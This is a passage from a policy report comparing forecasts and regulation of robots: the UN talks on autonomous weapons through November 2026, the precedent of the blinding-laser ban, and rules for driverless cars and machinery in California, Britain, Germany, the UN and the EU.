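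Relative to the length of their forecasts, the two groups of executives made errors of similar size, apart from Elon Musk's forecast of a million taxis. The car forecasts look much worse mainly because they covered longer periods. If a project takes three times as long as forecast, a six-month forecast is off by only a year, which people soon forget, but a four-year forecast is off by eight.

People outside the companies have often predicted dates that were too late, for robots as well as software. Rodney Brooks's date for a city taxi service was eight years too late on a generous reading, and the weapons experts of 2012 were at least six years too late. So a forecaster's position seems to explain a good deal of whether a forecast is early or late. It doesn't explain the laundry forecast, which was too early even though the researchers who made it weren't selling laundry robots.

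The reliability a task requires explains more. A model gets credit on a benchmark for every problem it solves, and a mathematician needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail first. A driverless taxi's successful trips don't make up for its failures in the same way. If reliability is what matters, robots whose failures can be tolerated should have arrived early. Attack drones arrived earlier than most forecasts predicted, even though they are physical machines that work outdoors against an enemy, because an army can send a second drone when the first one misses.

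But reliability can't be the whole explanation, since METR's figure for driving is a rate of improvement, not a level. A stricter standard means a machine needs more doublings, but it doesn't by itself make each doubling take 20 months instead of four.

The speed of feedback probably accounts for much of that difference. A program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in an hour, and another program can check the answers. A car has to drive for weeks to meet one unusual junction, and a person may have to decide whether it behaved well. METR's results on judgement support this explanation, because models were bad at designing evaluations even though the task requires no body. Artificial Analysis' robot tests show the same pattern. Every model could walk a simulated humanoid to its goal, a skill that is easy to train in simulation, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

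If that is right, better simulators should shorten the doubling time for robots, and sooner for walking and carrying than for handling cloth or food.

The apparent difference between cars and software may also come partly from which forecasts people have been able to score. Brooks, a sceptic about driverless cars, chose the executives' predictions that he marked as misses. Todd, who expected rapid progress, wrote about forecasts that had been too slow, so neither list is a random sample. Most of the car forecasts also date from before 2020, while the AI forecasts are from 2025, so the difference may partly reflect when the forecasts were made. Recent forecasts about general-purpose robots could help settle this, but few have reached their target dates.

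## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and both supporters and opponents of a treaty have used forecasts of when the weapons would work to argue their case. Campaigners wanted a *pre-emptive ban*, a prohibition agreed before a technology is in general use. Their argument required the weapons to seem close enough to justify a treaty but far enough away that no army yet relied on them.

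### The 2012 call for a ban

When Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, almost no government had spoken publicly about fully autonomous weapons. The organisation wanted an early treaty against developing, producing or using them, because countries become harder to persuade as they invest. A country that has bought a weapon, trained troops to use it and planned around it has much more to lose from a ban than a country that does not yet have it. The forecast that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away made an early treaty look practical, since diplomats seemed to have at least two decades to agree on one.

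In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend work on autonomous weapons while they discussed them. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up the subject, and they held four days of talks in May 2014.

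The CCW is a 1980 treaty with a general part and five protocols, each setting rules for one category of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

Opponents of a treaty also cited the state of the technology. In a working paper for the November 2017 talks, Russia called the lack of working samples of such weapons the main problem in the discussion. The concern was reasonable, because a rule written before anyone has seen a working weapon may cover the wrong things. But by the time samples exist, some countries will have made the investment that Human Rights Watch was worried about.

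### The Secretary-General's deadline

By 2023 the talks had produced eleven non-binding principles but no agreement to negotiate a treaty. That July António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and can't be used lawfully, and would regulate all others. He repeated the call in October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

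Guterres set 2026 as a deadline, not as a forecast of when the weapons would work, but it proved a better planning date than the 2012 range. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, a weapon that chose its own target killed civilians there.

Later descriptions of the deadline are less strict. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a date for *launching* negotiations. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026. An Austrian diplomat summarised the renewed appeal as a call to finish "as soon as possible".

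In November 2023, the CCW's parties gave their expert group the more modest job of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could draft parts of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group met for ten days a year.

The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The version in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition is close to the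 Pentagon's and would probably cover the Zaporizhzhia drone.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, where In den Bosch presented the report. He said it included a description of the weapons that was meant to last for years, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

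### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference had two proposals for a treaty before it when it opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, almost as many as the expert group had used in the previous three years, and a draft protocol by the end of that year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

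Russia blocked the conference agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how delegates weakened the text on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, also said that some countries had objected to "negotiate".

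The parties therefore gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting ends, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The group is due to meet in March 2027 and again from August to September.

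The expert group has to write an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of guidelines. This ambiguity probably matters more than the change of verb. By contrast, the committee on cybercrime that the General Assembly set up in 2019, at Russia's proposal, was told to "elaborate" a convention, and the Assembly adopted one five years later.

The result is still a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the group must now draft a whole instrument, not just elements of one. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Thöni told AFP the next stage should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which lawful weapons countries can regulate. That is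 a hopeful view, because Russia had just removed prohibitions and restrictions from the text.

### What the main parties want

At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that there were no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". He accepted that people should control the weapons but thought each country should decide how. He said Russia's position "remains unchanged". Russia had complained in 2017 that there were no working samples of autonomous weapons, but by September 2026 Ukrainians were taking apart Russian ones.

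The United States favours voluntary norms. The clearest official evidence is its vote on 29 October 2026 in a General Assembly committee, against a resolution that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel also voted against it, 163 countries voted in favour, and nine abstained. In 2023 the United States had supported a milder resolution, which mainly asked for a report on countries' views. It set out its reasoning in a 2018 paper for the expert group, arguing that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, and that governments should encourage such technology instead of stigmatising it.

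The seven countries behind the one-year proposal led the group that wants a binding protocol. Austria told the September meeting that another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate would settle nothing, and warned that countries would otherwise develop many different interpretations of the law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the wider group at 98, though Jurist describes those states as supporting a binding instrument *or open to negotiating one*. The 163 votes in October are an even looser measure of support, because the resolution didn't specify a binding instrument.

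China and Britain both welcomed the expert group's report in September and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept. Neither government committed to a treaty in its statement.

The ICRC wants binding rules but not a ban on every autonomous weapon. Under the position it adopted in 2021, governments would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people. They would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and require that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. During the conference, the ICRC urged governments to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Afterwards it said it regretted that they had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

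### How countries banned blinding lasers

Supporters of a pre-emptive ban usually cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Armies were already using lasers in the 1980s to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a portable laser might also destroy a soldier's eyesight from far away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, where doctors described how sudden, incurable blindness would affect large numbers of young soldiers.

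The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers. By the mid-1990s its army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale at arms fairs. In September 1995 the Pentagon changed its policy, and in October the CCW's parties adopted the protocol. It took effect in July 1998, six months after the twentieth country accepted it. The United States did not join until 2009.

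The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness in people who aren't looking through binoculars or other magnifying optics, so a laser rangefinder that blinds somebody by accident remains lawful. It prohibits using blinding lasers or supplying them to anyone else, but not making or owning them.

Countries banned blinding lasers after the first demonstrations but before wide use. Working prototypes existed in 1995, although the lasers are often described as a weapon banned before it was feasible. For anyone who thinks the first autonomous weapons have already appeared, this is a much more encouraging precedent than a ban that came before feasibility. It also suggests that a ban doesn't need an accurate long-range forecast, since diplomats in 1995 could look at a prototype and a sales brochure.

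The ban on blinding lasers seems to have worked mainly because armies didn't want them very much. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and the weapons would have threatened every army's own pilots and gunners. The ban exempted other lasers, so armies didn't have to give up anything useful. Permanent blindness also horrified people, for reasons that were easy to explain. The protocol contains no inspections, so fear of being caught can't have been the main reason it worked.

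### Why autonomous weapons are harder to ban

Armies want autonomous weapons much more than they wanted blinding lasers, mainly because autonomous weapons resist jamming and need fewer people. An earlier ban on a promising weapon didn't hold. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When they renewed the ban in 1907, several of the main military powers didn't sign, and by 1911 Italy was bombing Libya from aeroplanes.

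Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than blinding lasers. A blinding laser has a particular purpose, which an engineer can usually infer from its power and optics. A ban on weapons that select and engage targets could cover the guns that have defended ships against missiles for decades. Negotiators would have to exempt those guns without also exempting a drone that finds and attacks people.

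Verification may be the most difficult part. A software change can allow a drone that previously needed an operator's approval to attack without it, so inspectors could not tell how drones would be used by counting them in a warehouse. Wreckage is more informative. Investigators in Ukraine drew their conclusions from missing antennas and an unencrypted program, but an army could hide a violation by fitting an antenna and encrypting the software.

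The technology also comes largely from civilian industry. Any army that can get small drones, commercial chips and a freely available recognition model has most of the parts. No government will ban these parts, so export controls and factory inspections would be much less useful than they are for missiles. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has warned that autonomous weapons could soon be widely accessible (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

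These differences weaken the case for banning development and production more than the case for banning certain uses. The 1995 laser protocol didn't prohibit development, so Human Rights Watch asked for much more in 2012 than countries had agreed to in that protocol.

### Ban early, regulate later or rely on existing law

The best argument for banning the weapons before they are feasible is still the one about investment, and the talks since 2012 are consistent with it. Russia and the United States, which resisted most strongly in November 2026, are both major developers of military AI. This doesn't prove the argument, since both might have resisted any new limit on their forces, and Russia was already objecting when it said no samples of the weapons existed. Supporters of an early ban add that a simple prohibition is easier to explain and enforce than a list of permitted uses, and that it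 can be used to shame even countries that never sign.

An early ban depends on a forecast, however, and the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If it puts a weapon too early, diplomats may spend years negotiating over something that never works. The 2012 range erred the other way. It put the weapons at least 20 years away, which may have made a slow process look acceptable, though no one can know how governments would have behaved if the experts had said 12 years.

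Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would fail because armies would automate their weapons in small steps, with no obvious point at which to stop. They wanted governments to develop standards gradually from the existing law of war as they learned from experience. Their prediction about small steps was largely right. Ukrainian drones gained automatic navigation first and then automatic target tracking, and each step looked like a modest improvement.

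Waiting has improved the definition of autonomous weapons very little. Human Rights Watch was already writing in 2012 about weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and the expert group's draft of December 2025 used nearly the same words. The experience of the past few years is more useful for deciding which targets, areas and time limits to allow. Ten years ago, few negotiators would have guessed that a leading example would be a cheap Russian drone with a commercial chip, and they now know that jamming can cut off the operator, whatever the commander prefers.

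The best argument for Russia's reliance on existing law is that the law of war already applies to every weapon. An attack on civilians is a crime whether a person or a program chose the target. The 1977 Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. A new treaty would take years and would probably not restrain an army that already ignores the existing rules.

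The weakness of this position is that the existing rules rely on someone being able to apply them after launch. They don't specify how long a drone with no radio link may search or how large an area it may cover. Countries do their own legal checks and seldom publish them. New rules could fill these gaps without replacing the law of war.

Regulating particular uses seems the most realistic of the three approaches, partly because the evidence needed for it is now available. It was reasonable in 2012 to argue for banning the weapons before they existed, but a ban required an agreement within about a decade from a body that had not adopted a protocol since 2003.

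### Whether it is already too late

A ban on autonomous weapons could still be pre-emptive in the usual sense, which only requires it to come before general use. ABC News reports activists as saying that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not widely deployed. Some people think the chance for a pre-emptive ban has gone, and they are probably right if it has to come before first use. These weapons are still at an early stage, though a later one than blinding lasers were at in 1995, when no army had fielded them.

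If McAuliffe is right about how quickly such drones could spread, that stage may end before the expert group's mandate runs out at the end of 2028. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the conference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned the week before that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

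The usual reply is that governments can restrict the use of weapons that already exist. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and governments prohibited its use in war in 1925. A 1993 treaty banned possession, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. More than 160 countries have given up anti-personnel mines, which many of their armies had owned for decades.

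Both examples have limits. Armies gave up less than it seems when they gave up gas, because masks could protect troops against it. Mines are more useful, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Countries are evidently willing to ban a weapon they own, but less willing to keep the ban when they think they need the weapon.

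Rules on use would avoid some of the problems with banning the technology. The ICRC suggests limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would have excluded a propane tank at a petrol station, the kind of object investigators think the Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for, and applying it would not have required measuring how reliable the drone's software was. An army could comply with limits on area and time by changing a drone's mission settings. Violations would still be difficult to prove, although wreckage, stored programs and the pattern of attacks would give investigators some evidence.

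Russia or the United States can still block any such rules within the CCW, so supporters may negotiate them elsewhere. Countries tired of the CCW's slow pace agreed on the mine treaty outside it in 1997, about 14 months after Canada proposed one. They used a similar process for cluster munitions in 2008. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that a comparable effort on autonomous weapons would depend on how the next two years go and whether the majority is willing to act.

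A treaty made that way could be finished sooner and could contain real prohibitions, because no single country would have a veto. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine or cluster-munition treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Ukraine would also have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had refused. The treaty would mostly bind countries that have no autonomous weapons yet, the ones Human Rights Watch expected in 2012 to be the easiest to persuade.

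## Rules for civilian robots and driverless vehicles

Like the diplomats in Geneva, lawmakers who deal with civilian robots have had to decide when to write rules for machines whose arrival date nobody knew. Their task has been easier because a national parliament needs no other country's consent, and it can license a machine for a few streets and later withdraw the licence. Their rules usually don't cover military robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police use.

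### How long the rules took

The *lead time* of a rule is the time from the start of work on it to the day it becomes binding. The table measures lead times from the first bill, formal proposal or official work plan. Lawyers and engineers often prepare for years before that, so many true lead times are longer.

| Rule | Start | Adoption | Application | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's first rules for cars without a driver | September 2012 | February 2018 | April 2018 | 5 years 6 months |
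| Germany's law on driverless operation | February 2021 | May 2021 | July 2021, with detailed rules in July 2022 | 5 to 17 months |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | November 2023 | May 2024 | May 2026 for passenger-service permits; the rest expected in late 2027 | 2 years 6 months to about 4 years |
| UN regulation on automated driving | June 2019 | June 2026 (vote) | Late January 2027 at the earliest | 7 years 7 months |
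| California's revised rules | April 2025 | April 2026 | In stages from April 2026 | 1 year for the first parts |
| EU Machinery Regulation | April 2021 | June 2023 | 20 January 2027 | 5 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |

A rule can start to apply long after the final vote. For the Machinery Regulation, 43 of the 69 months from proposal to application come after the vote, to give manufacturers time to redesign products and engineers time to write technical standards.

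Germany looks quick partly because the count starts with the government's bill, though the governing parties had promised such a law in 2018. Britain's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began its review of driverless cars the same year. Counted from then, the British lead time is about nine years.

### Laws that came before the cars

Germany legalised driverless operation before any company there was ready to offer a regular service. Under the 2021 law, a Level 4 vehicle may operate without a driver once the federal vehicle authority has approved the vehicle and a regional authority has approved the area. The operator must appoint a *technical supervisor*, who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the vehicle must stop safely.

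The German transport ministry wanted driverless vehicles in regular service by 2022, which proved too early. In November 2022 the federal authority approved a system that lets cars park themselves, but only in one garage at Stuttgart airport. The mistake did little harm, because the law mostly set out a procedure for approving vehicles and left the choice of sensors and software to their makers.

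British ministers also forecast driverless cars too early. In 2017 the chancellor, Philip Hammond, expected them on the roads by 2021. When the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, ministers hoped for cars without safety drivers as soon as 2026. A year later, Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* reported that the first would appear in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

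This time the law caused much of the delay. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but Telematics Wire's *UK* (2025) noted that Britain still needed secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. The core aim, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, is for the cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation on ten draft safety principles closed only in September 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reported that the government had not yet responded to the evidence it had gathered by March on vehicle approval, data and enforcement.

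Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Taxi and bus services in Britain can therefore apply for permission before the full system exists.

### The UN vote of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully self-driving cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules came "a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to materialise". Driverless taxis were already operating, so the forum did not need to forecast when the technology would become feasible.

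Under the new rules, a car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The maker must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, and test the car on tracks and real roads. It must also fit the car with a data recorder and keep reporting on the car's performance after it goes on sale. The reporting matters because, as Kalra and Paddock calculated, no maker can drive enough miles before release to prove that its cars cause fewer deaths.

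The forum approved two documents because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China would have to write into their own law. The other is for countries, including Japan and most of Europe, that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. This second document counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which is too early for the second document.

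The forum also had to deal with older rules that assumed a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposed amendments to 88 existing regulations. If nobody writes new rules for a machine, it usually falls under old ones, which may forbid it by accident. The experts who drafted the amendments concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might later need their own vehicle categories.

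The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and supports the UN rules, called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### Approval by operating conditions

California regulates driverless cars without forecasting when they will work everywhere. A company applies to operate its cars under specific conditions of place, speed and weather, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves or rejects those conditions. The company can apply for a wider range of conditions when its cars improve. The DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) also requires the company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the approved conditions.

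A 2012 California law required the DMV to write rules by January 2015, but the rules for cars without a driver didn't take effect until April 2018. The delay probably did little harm, because the companies were late too. In October 2018, Waymo received the state's first permit to test cars without anyone at the wheel. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported that the permit covered day and night driving in a limited area, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour.

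In September 2021, the California DMV (2021) issued permits that let Cruise and Waymo charge passengers. Cruise could operate only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., on streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo's area grew in steps, including an expansion on 21 November 2025 beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

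Less than a year later, the DMV narrowed the permission. Legally, its order of 11 November 2026 changed Waymo's permits, though Kelety (2026) called it a ban in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The order covers the permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo will therefore probably have to use simulation, closed tracks or cars with a person at the wheel to show that its correction works.

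The order also shows a limit of this method. A permit can exclude a road or a speed because a map shows where they are, but the construction closures and police traffic breaks that led to the order can appear on any freeway at short notice. Excluding only the closures wouldn't help because the car can fail to recognise them, so the DMV had to exclude every freeway.

The rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let the department limit the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Before April 2026 the department had fewer explicit powers of this kind. In August 2023 it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Two months later, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash, the department suspended the company's driverless permits.

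Under the same rules, a company seeking a commercial permit must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then submit a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The mileage is weak evidence by itself. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the insurers' study of Waymo. The tests can reveal that a car is clearly not ready, but the DMV must rely mainly on the safety argument and on what happens after release.

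California's rules also distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a remote driver needs a special permit, while an assistant needs only an ordinary driving licence. The distinction makes sense as long as the assistant's advice can't override the car's safety checks.

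### Europe's rules for machines that move by themselves

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and is the main European law on the safety of industrial and commercial robots. It will apply from 20 January 2027. In *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the regulation's assessment rules for AI systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed in August 2026, after the EU had amended the regulation, that the overall date still stands.

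The regulation assumes that a person will be available to supervise robots that move by themselves, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of when robots will become fully autonomous. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive alerts remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to run when the function is off. The machine must also either work inside a protected zone or carry sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles.

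These requirements suit a warehouse robot in 2026 quite well but may suit later robots less well, because the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. Read strictly, this seems to rule out using the supervisory function to send a stuck robot a new path, the sort of advice that Waymo's remote workers give its cars. Even a robot that didn't need a supervisor would need a working link to one wherever the requirement applies.

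Safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" need a stricter assessment that involves an independent body. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define this phrase. It clearly covers a robot that keeps learning at work, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. Most robots sold today probably use networks that no longer learn.

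Robot foundation models can also make safety harder to assess. In a conventional factory robot, engineers can often test the system that stops the arm near a person separately from the program that moves the arm. A large network may do both jobs, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does when it adjusts its movements near people. An assessor would then have to judge much more of the robot's software, or the maker would have to add a separate safety system.

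Household robots may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances covered by European laws on electrical or radio equipment. A humanoid sold for domestic chores could arguably count as such an appliance. Those laws also require products to be safe, but they were not written with 70-kilogram machines that walk around a home in mind.

The European Commission can change the list of machines that need stricter assessment without a new law, and it must review the regulation by July 2028 and every four years after that. If current technology can't fully meet a safety requirement, the maker must come as close as possible. This last rule is a sensible way to handle an uncertain forecast, although people may disagree about what is possible.

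### Why Europe postponed its AI duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that act as safety components in certain products. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

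*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed both dates. High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain uses in hiring and policing, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The EU had spent more than three years agreeing on these duties. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

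The failed forecast was about the regulators' own work. The EU's stated reasons were late technical standards and late national authorities, not slower AI development than expected. A company can't easily show that it has met a general duty such as "robustness" until someone has written a test for it.

The Omnibus also changed which law applies to robots that count as machinery. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will be in force without these AI requirements, though its general safety duties will still apply. EUROGIP adds that the strength of the eventual protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

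### A missing standard for robots that can fall over

Most industrial robots can be made safe by stopping them and cutting the power to their motors. A humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody, so it needs a different emergency stop, perhaps one in which it steps away and crouches before switching off. Existing standards for factory robots were not written for machines that can fall when they lose power.

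The proposal for a new standard, published by Britain's standards body BSI, said that companies were already using such industrial robots, although no international safety standard for them existed or was in development. The resulting document, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By mid-2026 ISO had moved it to the next stage, a committee draft. Further rounds of comment and voting normally follow, so publication before the second half of 2027 seems unlikely.

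This standard was not based on a forecast, and work on it may have been too slow. The work started once there were real machines to study, which should make the requirements more realistic. Until it is finished, each maker and customer has to work out what counts as a safe stop. Standards are usually voluntary, but in the EU a product that follows an officially recognised one is presumed safe. Work on the European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

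The new standard won't apply to homes, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. The revised standard for ordinary industrial robots (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products too. An older standard, ISO 13482, covers some robots outside industry. But 1X began selling its Neo humanoid to households in October 2025, when the standard for balancing robots in factories was still a working draft.

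### When a rule comes too early or too late

The usual argument against regulating immature technology is that the rules outlast the reasons for them. California's treatment of lorries is a good example. When the state first regulated tests of self-driving vehicles in 2014, it excluded any that weighed 10,001 pounds or more. This was reasonable, since a heavy lorry can do far more damage than a car and nobody had one that was ready to drive itself. But the exclusion lasted until April 2026. By then, self-driving lorries were already carrying goods on Texas freeways, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

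Although the ban lasted twelve years, it held back a working technology for perhaps a year. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight in Texas without a driver only in spring 2025, and it soon put an observer back in the seat at the truck maker's request. California could also end the ban by changing a regulation, which is easier than changing a statute. Fredly, in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2023 bill against driverless lorries because the DMV already had enough authority to write suitable rules. If he had signed it, the state might have needed another act of the legislature to allow them.

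When rules come late, on the other hand, members of the public can become test subjects without their consent. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require one. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

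The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. California's permit might not have prevented the death, because it did not then require anyone outside the company to examine the software. But a state could have required companies to supervise safety drivers properly without knowing when driverless cars would be ready.

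If Waymo's cars do cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, a rule that kept them off the road until they were perfect would have led to more injuries. This is a good reason to allow supervised testing and limited services early, but not to leave out basic rules on permits, crash reports and responsibility, which don't require a forecast.

California was slow even with some of those. Police could not give an ordinary traffic ticket to a car with no driver, so in September 2025 officers in San Bruno had to let a Waymo go after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Under the 2026 rules, they can send the company a notice of the violation. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", and that what matters is what happens afterwards. The DMV can now restrict a permit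 over a pattern of violations, and losing access to freeways has almost certainly cost Waymo more than any ticket would.

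## What the cases share and how they set the date for rules

The table compares five kinds of robot as they stood in early December 2026.

| Robot | Forecast | Present state | Main missing capability | Tolerance of error | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Companies mostly named dates between 2017 and 2021 | Taxis without drivers in parts of some cities | Coping with rare events such as road closures | Very low | Permits in California; UN regulation from late January 2027 at the earliest |
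| Attack drones | 2032 to 2042 (made in 2012) | Have probably chosen their own targets in a few attacks | Telling military targets from civilian ones | High | Law of war; drafting of an "instrument" until 2028 |
| Ground combat robots | Within a decade (made in 2025) | Common, but under remote control | Crossing rough ground alone | Fairly low | Same as for drones |
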